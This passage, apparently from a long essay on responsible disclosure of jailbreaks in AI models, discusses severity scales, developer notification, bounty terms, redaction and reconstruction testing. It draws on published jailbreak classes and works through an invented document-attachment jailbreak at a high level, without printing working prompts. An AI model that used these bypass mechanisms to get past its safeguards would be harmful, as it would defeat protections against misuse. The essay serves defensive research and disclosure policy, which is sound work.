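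Raters may also disagree about how easy the jailbreak is to use. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), an account of Anthropic's scale on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, takes this axis to mean whether someone could automate the technique and build it into a tool. On that reading, the invented finding scores high from the start because its discoverer has already automated it, and publishing the template changes only how easily others can get it. That may be the right way for a developer to rate a reported jailbreak, but for a decision to publish, it is more useful to score what a reader who has the text would still have to do, as the table does.

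The scales fit a single narrow prompt less well. Suppose the researcher publishes one prompt that makes the agent attack one particular target. The prompt is easy to find and use, so it would score 3 on both of those axes. If the rater scores the technique, scope stays at 3 and the sum is 11, the same as for the template. If the rater scores only what the prompt does, scope falls to 0 and the sum is 8, one point more than for the description. I would use 11 if readers can easily change the target and 8 if they can't. A one-point difference between invented scores is too small to rank the prompt against the description, and it doesn't account for the fact that the prompt may stop working within a week.

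### When no fix is in sight

Anthropic's draft accounts for how long a jailbreak will keep working in one place, its rule for raising the final level. The sum of the four scores sets a minimum, and a rater may go higher if that sum seems to understate the danger. One listed reason for doing so is that no near-term mitigation exists, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Other reasons include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other known ones.

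A rater has to apply the first reason to the particular class, not to jailbreaks in general. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If "no mitigation" meant that some jailbreak would always remain possible, every jailbreak would therefore qualify for a higher rating. A researcher can more usefully ask whether this developer can stop most new prompts of this class within weeks.

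If the answer is no, the higher rating counts mainly against publishing a template or a working prompt, because either would stay usable for as long as the class does. It also counts against publishing a detailed description, but less so when few readers could turn it into a working prompt. In the worked example without a fix, the description came to 9,000 person-days and the prompt to 162,000.

The draft lets a rater raise a finding's level but not lower it below the initial one, so a jailbreak that the developer can block in a day gets no reduction. Two findings can therefore receive the same level even if one will work for two weeks and the other for six months, unless a rater chooses to raise the second. In the worked example, the class description comes to 700 person-days over two weeks and 9,000 over six months. A researcher who relies on either scale should therefore record an estimate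 of how long the class will last next to the score.

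## Who should get which level of detail, and when

A researcher can give different readers different levels of detail at different times. The affected developer can have a working template today, other developers an explanation of the class next week, and the public a general account some months later. Attackers gain nothing from the private steps unless somebody leaks the material, so most of the defensive benefit can come before anything is public.

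### What each reader can do with the text

| Reader | A working prompt | A template | An explanation of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected developer | Confirms the report and blocks the prompt | Measures how many requests are affected and generates training examples | Looks for variants that nobody has reported and attempts a class-level fix |
| Other developers | Check whether the same text works on their models | Check a whole domain of requests | Write versions suited to their own models |
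| Government institute | Confirms one result independently | Compares the problem across companies | Judges whether a fix covers the class |
| Vetted researchers | Reproduce one result | Check the reported success rates | Try to get past the fix and develop new defences |
| The public | Anyone can misuse it until the developer blocks it | Anyone can misuse it for many requests | Companies can test their own filters, and skilled attackers can convert it |

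The affected developer should normally get all three levels of detail at once. It can already do whatever it likes with its own model, so the report gives it no new means of misuse, and each level speeds up a different part of the repair. The researcher can still redact the harmful output, as Barton-Cooper did when he wrote to xAI, because the developer's staff can reproduce it from the prompt.

An explanation of the jailbreak class is often more useful to other developers than a working prompt. A prompt tuned to one company's model may fail on another's even though a reworded version would succeed, so a failed prompt is little evidence that the second model resists the class.

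Government institutes can test several companies' models and don't sell their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for jailbreaks both to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. For either purpose it needs a template or several prompts, because one working prompt doesn't show how serious a problem is.

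Vetted researchers are people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Many of them can work with a prompt that the developer has already blocked, which is much safer to circulate than one that still works. Members of the public can't be vetted, so published details that help a company test its customer-service assistant also reach people who want to misuse the model.

### Why a class needs wider private notice

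When a prompt works on only one model, only that model's developer can fix the problem, but a jailbreak class usually affects several developers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". In April and May 2024, Microsoft tested a technique it called Skeleton Key and found that it worked on seven models from six developers, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If only one of the six had known about it and repaired its model, attackers could still have used the technique on the other five developers' models.

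Sending the report to more organisations makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent, with five recipients and about 64 per cent with 50. The 2 per cent is invented, but at any plausible rate the chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. This is a good reason to notify only organisations that can repair or test something.

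The researcher can also limit what an early leak would reveal by first giving other developers only the explanation and the names of the models tested. Those developers can ask for the template once they find that their own models are vulnerable. This order makes less sense when the class is so simple that the explanation is practically a prompt.

The notices should go out at about the same time. If one company updates its classifier weeks before the others hear of the problem, people who regularly probe that company's model may see what it has started to block and try it on other companies' models.

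### How finders of known classes have acted

Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking* on 2 April 2024. According to the post, the company had already briefed other AI developers, shared the details confidentially with researchers at universities and competing companies, and put some mitigations in place on its own systems. The post doesn't specify how much notice the others had.

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing:

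- It wanted a fix as soon as possible and hoped that other researchers would help.
- It wanted developers and researchers to get used to sharing such exploits openly.
- The attack was very simple and people had already studied shorter versions, so somebody else would probably find it soon.
- The models of the day did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", which made it a good time to work on the problem.

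Anthropic did need help fixing the jailbreak. Training the model to refuse such prompts only delayed it, although checking and altering prompts before the model read them cut the success rate from 61 to 2 per cent in one case. If Anthropic was right that others would soon find the attack, that was also a good reason to publish. Wanting a culture of sharing is a better reason to tell other developers than to tell everyone. Anthropic also argued from the models' limited abilities, but it warned that future models might be more dangerous, so a researcher who finds a class of jailbreak today can't simply reuse that argument.

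Microsoft handled Crescendo in much the same way that month. It shared its technical findings with other vendors so they could check whether they were affected and act as they saw fit, and it updated its own products, including the Copilot assistants. Its ordinary filters had missed the attack because no single message in the conversation looked harmful. Microsoft made the attack significantly less effective by running its existing detectors on the whole conversation, without improving the detectors themselves. Another company could have worked out this fix from an explanation of the mechanism, but probably not from a single message in a Crescendo conversation.

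Both companies were developers telling their peers, and their staff knew whom to contact. They also had to fix their own models, which gave them a reason not to publish too early. An independent researcher usually has neither those contacts nor that incentive.

The UK AI Security Institute gave at least six weeks' notice of its boundary-point attack in 2026. Davies and colleagues saw no simple fix to wait for, arguing that the attack "is not a one-off vulnerability that can be patched" because it exploits basic properties of defences that rely on classifiers. They published because they thought many defenders should know about it, including people outside the field of jailbreaking. They also saw a practical remedy in the work: developers can monitor patterns across many interactions as well as judging each one separately. They judged that this benefit outweighed the small additional risk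 of informing attackers.

The six weeks therefore gave the companies time to prepare, though not to remove the weakness. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both developed mitigations for this attack, and that it continues to work with the two companies to test their defences. Neither the paper nor the post mentions notifying anyone else. If the weakness is common to defences that rely on classifiers, other companies that use them should have heard about it privately too, and perhaps they did.

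The jailbreaker Pliny began to share his techniques publicly after several companies ignored his private warnings, according to a Time report cited in Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). This is third-hand and presumably rests on his own account, but it is easy to believe, given that xAI did not reply to Barton-Cooper. Pliny has also worked with OpenAI on its safeguards, so he is evidently willing to cooperate with a company that responds. He now runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 members who develop new jailbreaks together. Sharing a technique with a group that large is much the same as publishing it, whatever its members intend.

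### Where a report can go

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws. That figure overstates how hard it is to report a jailbreak, since many of these companies sell data-science tools. Among companies that provide models, only 8 per cent had no channel.

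The greater difficulty is that many reporting channels don't accept jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that policies treated jailbreaks as in scope only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for prompt injection and 90 per cent for attempts to extract a copy of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google points people to the feedback tools in its products instead. The two tried these and found a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting unlawful content. Both are for complaints about a particular answer, with nowhere to describe a method and no promise that anyone will act.

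Excluding jailbreaks from a disclosure policy can also leave researchers without legal protection. Testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Two thirds of the disclosure policies that mention AI include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws in good faith, according to Piao and colleagues. But if a policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, its safe harbour may not cover them.

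A company may leave a report unanswered for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They also list understaffed safety teams and disorganisation as possible explanations, and no public evidence shows which of these applied to any particular report.

#### Bounty programmes and their terms

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay for findings related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the submission against criteria the researcher can't see.

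Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without express consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Such terms do little harm when applied to a single working prompt, because few people have a legitimate need for the exact text after the company has blocked it. They do much more harm when applied to a class, because "findings" presumably includes the explanation of why a jailbreak works, so the researcher can't publish even a general account. It is also unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to one company may tell another company that has the same weakness.

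Before submitting anything, a researcher who suspects that a jailbreak class affects several developers should test other companies' models, then ask the company offering the reward for written permission to notify those companies and a government institute. If the company refuses, the researcher has to choose between the reward and the freedom to warn others.

Some people already decline such terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that most Hacker News comments on OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 were critical. One user whose work was close to the subject thought a non-disclosure agreement "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of what capable testers do, but a programme that deters even a few of them loses reports, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak instead.

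Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids most of these problems. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that the two programmes differ because of outside pressure after the government's intervention in June, not because the risks differ in severity. A biological jailbreak is indeed hardly less dangerous than a cyber one. Biological prompts and outputs may warrant stricter secrecy, but that doesn't justify preventing a researcher from warning a second developer.

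#### Routes that reach several companies

Reporting to each developer separately takes time, and some may not reply. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told the makers of several commercial language systems about a flaw that all the systems shared. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

CERT/CC, which coordinates fixes for software flaws, can notify many vendors about one flaw, and no single vendor can suppress the report indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as a first step towards the institution they want, but it is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to take part.

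Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information of this kind under an agreement the Forum arranged. An explanation and a set of test prompts could reach several companies quickly this way. An outside researcher apparently has to rely on a member to pass the finding on, and the members don't publish how much they share. Developers outside the Forum need to be notified separately.

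Government institutes have had good results working directly with developers. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that AISI found over a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards when the company gave it deep access that the public doesn't have, and that these findings led to fixes. CAISI, its American counterpart, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The flaws let an attacker control a user's session or impersonate the user, so they were closer to ordinary software flaws than to jailbreaks. By contrast, one jailbreak found through Anthropic's work with government testers was so severe that the company restructured its whole safeguard system instead of patching the flaw, according to CyberScoop.

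A standard waiting period is unlikely to suit both cases. The companies had also invited the testers, so the results are a poor guide to how quickly the companies would act on a stranger's report.

In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, proposed principles for programmes that collect reports of ways to bypass AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that they drew on the NCSC's existing guidance for software flaws and on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the main principles are that a programme should have a clear scope, the developer should deal with known weaknesses before launch, and reports should be easy to track and reproduce.

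The last principle favours reports that include a working prompt. For jailbreak classes, the two bodies asked for more research on how companies could work together on attacks that transfer between models, and left open how public such programmes should be. The principles are therefore useful to a developer that wants to handle individual reports well, but a researcher with a new class still has to do most of the coordination.

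### Keeping the prompts confidential and publishing a summary

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. A researcher would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe the work "at a high level" once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. The researcher could also tell governments and other affected developers. They note that in software security, such periods used to last a few months, and researchers could share findings privately with affected parties in the meantime.

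The proposal treats the class description as the safer part of a finding, contrary to the claim that a description is more hazardous than a prompt. The proposal is right about findings that are hard to rebuild from a description, such as the Institute's attack. It is also right when the developer has already blocked the rest of the class, or when earlier papers describe the mechanism in as much detail as the summary would.

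The set period also gives the developer a deadline, because people will eventually learn that the weakness existed and how long the company took to fix it. Under an indefinite agreement, a company could leave its model unrepaired without ever having to explain why.

Treating prompts and summaries differently doesn't work when the summary is all an attacker needs, as it was for the Fable 5 technique and very nearly was for the jailbreaks in verse. An agreement that kept the exact poems confidential but allowed a paper about jailbreaking with poetry would have protected the less important part of the finding.

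A jailbreak class that is easy to use from a short description is riskier to publish, but it is often easy to discover as well, so secrecy delays attackers less. The researcher should usually decide based on whether anyone else has found the class yet. If someone else has already posted something similar, a summary adds little risk. Otherwise, the researcher should wait for a fix that covers the whole class, even if the agreed period has passed.

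"After a fix" is also ambiguous. A developer might block the reported prompt and declare the problem solved while other prompts in the class still work. If a summary were published then, readers could use it to write new prompts that worked. It would be better to wait until the developer blocks most of a set of prompts from the same class that it hasn't seen, which the researcher has held back or a government institute has written. If the class works on several companies' models, each company should pass this test, or at least have had a fair chance to, before the summary is published.

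If the developer has done nothing by the expiry date, the agreement also allows the researcher to describe a class that still works. The researcher can choose to publish less. Saying that the developer has left a serious weakness open for six months puts pressure on the company and reveals much less than explaining the mechanism.

The phrase "full prompts" also leaves a gap. It clearly covers a working prompt, but it may not cover a template with a blank in it or a program that generates prompts but may not contain any. Both are more hazardous than a single narrow prompt, so an agreement should name them. It should also cover any ranking of which variants work best on which model, since that could otherwise be treated as high-level information.

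In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by published criteria, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and help the researcher publish once the waiting period ended. It could also hold shared sets of prompts for companies to train their classifiers on. A clearinghouse would suit jailbreak classes better than any single company's programme does. But a store of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention secure hosting without describing it. The clearinghouse would need security that matched this risk, and should probably delete or archive offline whatever developers no longer need.

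### When the developer does not answer

No reply from a general safety address may only mean that nobody qualified has read the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact people on the relevant teams personally before anyone paid attention. A researcher without such contacts can ask an established safety organisation to make the introduction, or send the report through CERT/CC or a government institute. The message should give the severity, the models affected and the date of the researcher's next step. The researcher should send the template only after someone has confirmed a secure way to receive it.

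The other affected developers should not have to wait for the one that hasn't replied. They can fix their own models, and one of them may be able to reach that company through the Frontier Model Forum.

If the developer hasn't answered by the date, the researcher can publish that the weakness exists, which harms it allows, and when the developer heard about it. Naming the model puts more pressure on the company but also shows attackers where to look. After a year, Barton-Cooper disclosed somewhat more than this, including success rates and the names of the component techniques.

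Some researchers publish everything to force a repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite one person's recent disclosure of six flaws in Microsoft's products as a warning of what can happen when a vendor threatens researchers or breaks its commitments. Publishing everything is a particularly bad gamble for jailbreaks, because a published prompt is least harmful when the developer blocks it within days, and a developer that has ignored months of private warnings is the least likely to do that. Publicity might make the company act, but a statement without the prompt may attract nearly as much attention.

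### When no fix is possible

A developer that can't remove a weakness from its hosted model may still have other defences. The Institute published its attack with advice to monitor patterns across many interactions, which a company could do without making its classifier any harder to fool. In a case like this, the public account should include the explanation, because defenders need it to know what to monitor. If the researcher knows of no such measure, publishing the explanation mainly helps attackers, so vetted researchers should get it first, with time to look for a defence. Anthropic recruited help with many-shot jailbreaking by publishing, but private sharing was also possible, since it had already given the details to researchers at universities and rival companies.

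For open-weight models, the developer and the companies that host the current release should both get the template privately, because the developer can train its next release to resist the class and the hosts can add a classifier. Waiting a few months before publishing a prompt doesn't protect the copies that people have already downloaded, so no delay makes a working prompt or template harmless. *Policy Pulse* argues that disclosure programmes should also account for retrained versions of these models.

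A description of the class can still be worth publishing if it helps other developers avoid the same weakness and few readers could turn it into a working prompt. Otherwise, the researcher can withhold it and set a date to reconsider. The reasons for withholding it may disappear within months, for instance if someone else publishes the mechanism or most users move to a newer model.

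## Writing the public version and testing it before release

After giving the affected developers notice, the researcher writes the public version. A typical jailbreak paper has a title, an explanation of the mechanism, results for each model, ablations (experiments that remove one part of the prompt at a time to see which parts matter), examples, code and data. Some of these help defenders much more than attackers and others do the reverse, so it makes sense to decide how much detail to publish for each one separately.

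### The parts of a write-up

| Part | Gives a defender | Gives an attacker | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | A reason to read on | The name of the class, which is sometimes enough | The safeguard that failed |
| Mechanism | A way to write test prompts and look for a fix | A starting point for conversion | What the safeguard fails to check, without how to exploit it |
| Results by model | Pressure on slow developers, and help in choosing a model | A list of the easiest targets | Results pooled across models, or named results after a fix |
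| Ablations | The features a classifier should detect | The parts of a prompt worth copying | The same figures with numbered parts |
| Examples | Evidence that the jailbreak is real | A text to copy, or harmful output to use | A harmless imitation, or an expert's verdict on the output |
| Code | A way to repeat the test | Prompts without skill | The scoring program without the prompt generator |
| Data | Material for training and testing classifiers | A stock of prompts to try | Counts and scores, with the prompts on request |

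The title of the paper on jailbreaks in verse gave attackers most of what they needed, while "boundary point jailbreaking" gives a reader almost nothing to try. If a jailbreak class is easy to use once named, the researcher should probably keep the name out of the title and abstract, because many more people will see those than will read the paper.

The mechanism is the part defenders need most and the hardest to trim. It often helps to describe it from the defender's side. If a paper explains that a filter checks each message separately and misses where the whole conversation is heading, a company knows what to change. Microsoft made Crescendo much less effective by making that change. An attacker can infer the approach from the same explanation but still has to devise the conversation.

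Barton-Cooper worried that naming the most vulnerable models would point attackers towards them. He named them anyway because he wanted defenders and the public to know that the weakness still hadn't been fixed. Naming vulnerable models is easier to justify a year after the first report than a week after it.

An expert's assessment can often replace an excerpt from a harmful answer. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the answers Barton-Cooper had obtained and judged that they gave extensive, actionable detail, although some instructions were incomplete or scientifically flawed. Readers learn more about the jailbreak's severity from this assessment than from the openings of harmful answers, which he also printed with the procedures removed.

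Code is usually the easiest part to withhold. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), a paper on getting dangerous help out of well-behaved models, withholds the program that automates its attack because an unrestricted release would make misuse easier. Qualified researchers can apply for access. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) publishes two sets of test probes, one of 17 and one of 60, all based on known techniques, along with the mock applications they target, but withholds the engine that runs them.

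The opposite choice can also be reasonable. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes planting a hidden flaw in a model through fine-tuning, a short course of extra training. It publishes the attack method because the attack takes little more than one idea, whereas checking a model for the flaw depends on details that are easy to miss. It also publishes the detectors, and restricts access only to the sabotaged models. This reasoning works when the attack is easy and the defence is fiddly. It often doesn't apply to a jailbreak template, which takes effort to build and which the developer can start blocking as soon as it has a private copy.

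### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* probably has the fullest stated policy on these choices. It tests eight open-weight models. Its main measure is the resilience gap, the rise in the share of unsafe answers when a harmful request is put inside a jailbreak. On average that share rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

| Public | Open only to authorised reviewers |
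|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and resilience gap | Each model's results by type of harm or attack |
| Results by type of harm, pooled across models | The prompts, the answers and the human labels |
| Results by attack category, pooled across models | Which attacks it used, with their templates, settings and code |
| The scoring rules and the automatic judge's error rates | The models that make up the judge, and their instructions |

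MLCommons treated every release as irreversible, so it judged each one by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. For each type of harm, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be, and whether the content had any lawful use. It also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether they were short of information or of materials; a detailed result is most dangerous when they lack information.

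MLCommons considered more than severity when deciding how much detail to publish. For weapons of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models. It scrutinised child sexual exploitation just as closely, but expects to publish results for each model in future because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. It is withholding them for now because it cannot yet give proper margins of error, which is a concern about accuracy more than misuse.

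The pooled results could still help an inexperienced attacker decide where to start. The two most effective attack categories produced unsafe answers about a third of the time, while four others did so 12 to 15 per cent of the time. But these figures cover broad families of attack averaged over eight models, so they are much less useful than knowing which particular attack works on which model.

Since MLCommons used only published attacks, it never had to decide whether to reveal something new about how jailbreaks work.

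### Naming the components and withholding the combination

In September 2026, Barton-Cooper named the known techniques in his template but withheld how they fit together. He marked each cut, which lets readers see how much is missing. Anyone who requests the full account has to give their name, organisation and intended use. He also said that something is missing from the reporting of jailbreaks if an independent researcher has to make decisions about what to withhold alone.

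Researchers made a similar choice three years earlier. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreaks that get a model to play a character who would comply. In a note on the first page, they explain that they described their methods in general terms, left out specific prompts that people could easily misuse, and told the developers before publishing. They were following earlier work in doing so, and the practice was already something of a custom.

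However, their paper still describes the attack's workflow. It leaves out the exact prompts, but a capable language model can now help a reader write those. Barton-Cooper withheld more, because his cuts cover how the attack works as a whole, which was also the only new part of his finding.

### How a redacted text still gives the method away

Readers can reconstruct a method from a paper's reference list. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks, for example, can be combined in sets of four in 766,480 ways, but a paper that names four techniques and cites a source for each narrows these to one. The reader still has to arrange and word the parts, but that may not take long with a language model's help. Barton-Cooper's post carries some of this risk, as he recognised. A safer text would cite a survey that covers dozens of techniques and keep the exact list for the private version, though the people who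 discovered the techniques would then lose some credit.

Ablation results can reveal which part of a jailbreak matters most. When Barton-Cooper removed one component of his template, the template's success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 98 percentage points. Removing another made almost no difference on any model he tested. An attacker could have learned what to keep and what to leave out from these two results if the components had been named. Barton-Cooper numbered them instead, so readers learn that the effect depends heavily on one component but not which one. Numbering doesn't hide the components if the text discusses them in the same order or a passing remark identifies one.

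Some research tools need few changes to become a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper's template began as part of a program that generated realistic examples of AI agents misbehaving, which researchers need to train monitors. He had planned to publish the program, but then he wondered whether somebody could misuse its main prompt, and he turned that prompt into a jailbreak within hours. If he had released the program and later redacted his paper on the jailbreak, the redaction would have protected very little. He advises researchers to ask how many changes a tool would need before it worked as an attack.

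Any cut also has to be made in every copy of the text. Earlier versions of a paper, the history of a code repository and the slides from a talk may still contain the deleted passage.

### What outsiders can no longer check

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) objects on principle to withholding findings. It calls this "security through obscurity", which does not stop adversaries from discovering the failures themselves. Yet the paper leaves out its exact tasks, its scoring rubrics and the examples in several prompts. The two positions are compatible because defenders must know about a weakness to repair it, but most of them don't need the exact text that exploits it.

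Redaction makes results harder to reproduce, which matters in a field where published success rates are often unreliable. Souly and colleagues knew enough about one attack, translating requests into Scots Gaelic, to test it and show that it worked much worse than claimed. MLCommons also failed to match some published success rates, partly because papers define success differently and partly because newer models resist older attacks. Outsiders need the original prompts and answers to distinguish these causes from a mistake. For this reason, JailbreakBench, another test suite, requires researchers to publish the attacks they submit.

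The MLCommons report contains a discrepancy that outsiders can't explain. On a sample of answers that people had labelled, its automatic judge wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe answers as unsafe. At that error rate, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of all answers in the benchmark, even if every answer had been safe, but it flagged only 18.65 per cent under attack. The judge must have behaved quite differently on the benchmark, but finding out why would require the withheld answers. MLCommons deserves some credit for publishing the error rates, because outsiders couldn't have noticed the discrepancy without them and they are of no use to an attacker.

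Controlled access can restore some of what redaction removes. MLCommons keeps its full evidence for authorised auditors and recommends confidential appendices that only reviewers can read. It reports that one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code so far, which is better than no review but not fully independent.

*Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models against removal of their safety training, shows how much of a study can remain public. It releases scores and counts from which readers can recompute its statistics without seeing any dangerous text, and reserves its full scoring rubric for vetted researchers. It states that the public code alone is not enough to repeat the training runs or judge the answers again, so readers can't check whether each answer deserved its score.

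Credit is harder to assign when nobody can see what a researcher found. One remedy is to publish a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. *Fool's Gold* publishes hashes for its data and attack specifications. A researcher could publish the hash of a withheld template on the day of the first report. If there were a dispute later, the researcher could show the file to a referee, who would compute the hash again. The file should also contain random text, because otherwise anyone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash. A hash proves only that the file existed by that date, so the referee would still have to check that the template worked.

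Barton-Cooper says his template slightly predates Pliny's similar one. A dated hash could help settle claims like this. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also credit finders by name and pay them a bounty funded by the developers.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists once tried to publish a redacted account for the public and a full one for approved readers, but gave up. In September 2011, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka had led similar work in the United States and Japan. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

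The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December all 23 members recommended that the journals remove key parts and share them only with researchers who needed them. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board wanted to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments because it thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk. The journals agreed, although *Science* asked the government for a written plan to give the details to responsible scientists who requested them.

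In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication, and the board then looked at revised versions of the papers. In March, the board voted unanimously for publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 for the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

The board's stated reason was that the research now looked less dangerous than it had at first. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that another reason was that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. This is one member's account, but it fits the condition *Science* had set.

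Controlled access therefore has to exist before a paper relies on it. Somebody must hold the material, decide who qualifies and answer requests for years. This should be easier for jailbreaks, because the most important readers work at a few developers and government institutes. It becomes harder if the researcher also wants to include academics in many countries.

A jailbreak also differs from a virus in that the developer of a hosted model may be able to block it, so the restrictions may only need to last until there is a fix for the whole class. Fouchier's case is also a warning about talks, because he presented his main result at a conference before the board reviewed his paper. A researcher who explains a jailbreak class in a talk has made the description public, even if the paper later omits it.

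### One invented finding in three drafts

Suppose a researcher finds that Alder, an invented AI assistant, checks attached documents less strictly than typed messages. A certain type of document, laid out in a certain way, gets Alder to answer most harmful requests. A second invented assistant, Birch, has the same weakness, while a third, Cedar, resists the attack. The developers of Alder and Birch have since retrained their classifiers. In the first draft below, the words in parentheses stand for details a real draft would spell out.

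> Alder answered 81 of 100 harmful requests when we placed them in (the type of document) with (two features of its layout). Without the second feature, it answered 9. Birch answered 74 and Cedar 3. Our program for producing the documents is available online.

This draft is too specific, even though it contains no prompt. An attacker learns what to build, which feature is essential and which assistants to try, and can download the program instead of building it. The developers needed these details but already have them from the private report.

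> We have found a serious weakness in the safeguards of a leading AI assistant. We urge all companies to review their security.

This draft is too vague for defenders. A company that runs a customer-service assistant cannot tell whether the warning applies to it or what to review. Readers also cannot judge whether the claim is true. Attackers still learn that a search would be worthwhile, so the draft carries a small risk with almost no benefit.

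> Some AI assistants check attached documents less strictly than typed messages. We tested three, and two answered most of our harmful requests when we put them in a document. Both developers have updated their classifiers, which now block at least 95 of 100 new prompts we had held back. Companies should check documents as strictly as messages, and check the two together. Developers, government institutes and vetted researchers can ask us for the full results.

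A company can act on this version by sending its own test requests in documents. The company also learns that the developers have blocked most of the class and not just the reported prompt. The draft omits the type of document, the layout, the ablation and the program. Customers would want to know which two assistants were weak, and the researcher could reasonably name them now that both have a fix. Readers must also take the figure of 95 on trust, though a government institute could confirm it.

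A skilled attacker who reads the third draft learns that documents are worth trying. Authors are poor judges of what a stranger can work out from their text because they already know the answer, and the draft's author probably thinks this detail gives little away.

### Running a reconstruction test

A researcher can test whether a draft reveals enough to rebuild the attack by asking people who have not seen the withheld parts to try. Davies and colleagues came closest to this test when they watched experienced engineers work from their redacted paper on the boundary-point attack. They concluded that a real attack would still take substantial further work. A fuller test would also measure what people can do without the draft.

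The testers should be vetted staff, both experienced jailbreakers and beginners, who have agreed to keep the results confidential. The researcher divides them at random into two groups. One gets the draft, while the other gets only the existing literature and is told that a weakness exists. If both groups succeed equally fast, the draft adds little to what attackers could already do, and there is little to gain by cutting it further.

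Testers need to attack the model as it was before the fix, because failure against the repaired model might only show that the fix works. The developer can give them an isolated copy that is set to refuse a harmless topic in place of a dangerous one. If the real safeguards are stronger, success on the harmless topic is only a rough guide to whether the attack would work on the dangerous one. Testers can isolate an open-weight model by running it on an offline computer.

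Some testers should have a capable AI model that does not refuse this kind of work, because attackers can get one. The model should run where no outside company can keep a copy of the draft. The testers should also have everything that will be public, including the cited papers and any code, so that the test covers reference lists and research tools. An AI agent can make many attempts by itself, and the researcher can reset it before testing a revised draft. People remember what they have read, so each revision needs new human testers.

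For every tester, including those who fail, the researcher records:

- the hours and money spent, and the number of attempts
- how many attempts a classifier flagged, since a real attacker might have lost the account
- the share of new requests that the rebuilt attack gets answered
- the sentences in the draft that helped most

The researcher should also write down before the test which results will lead to cuts, and leave a copy with the developer or a government institute. Otherwise, a researcher who wants to publish may be tempted to explain away a bad result. The rule might be to cut the text if at least half the testers with the draft succeed within 40 hours and fewer than half of those without it do. A severe finding would call for a stricter rule.

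Here are invented results for the example, with six testers in each group:

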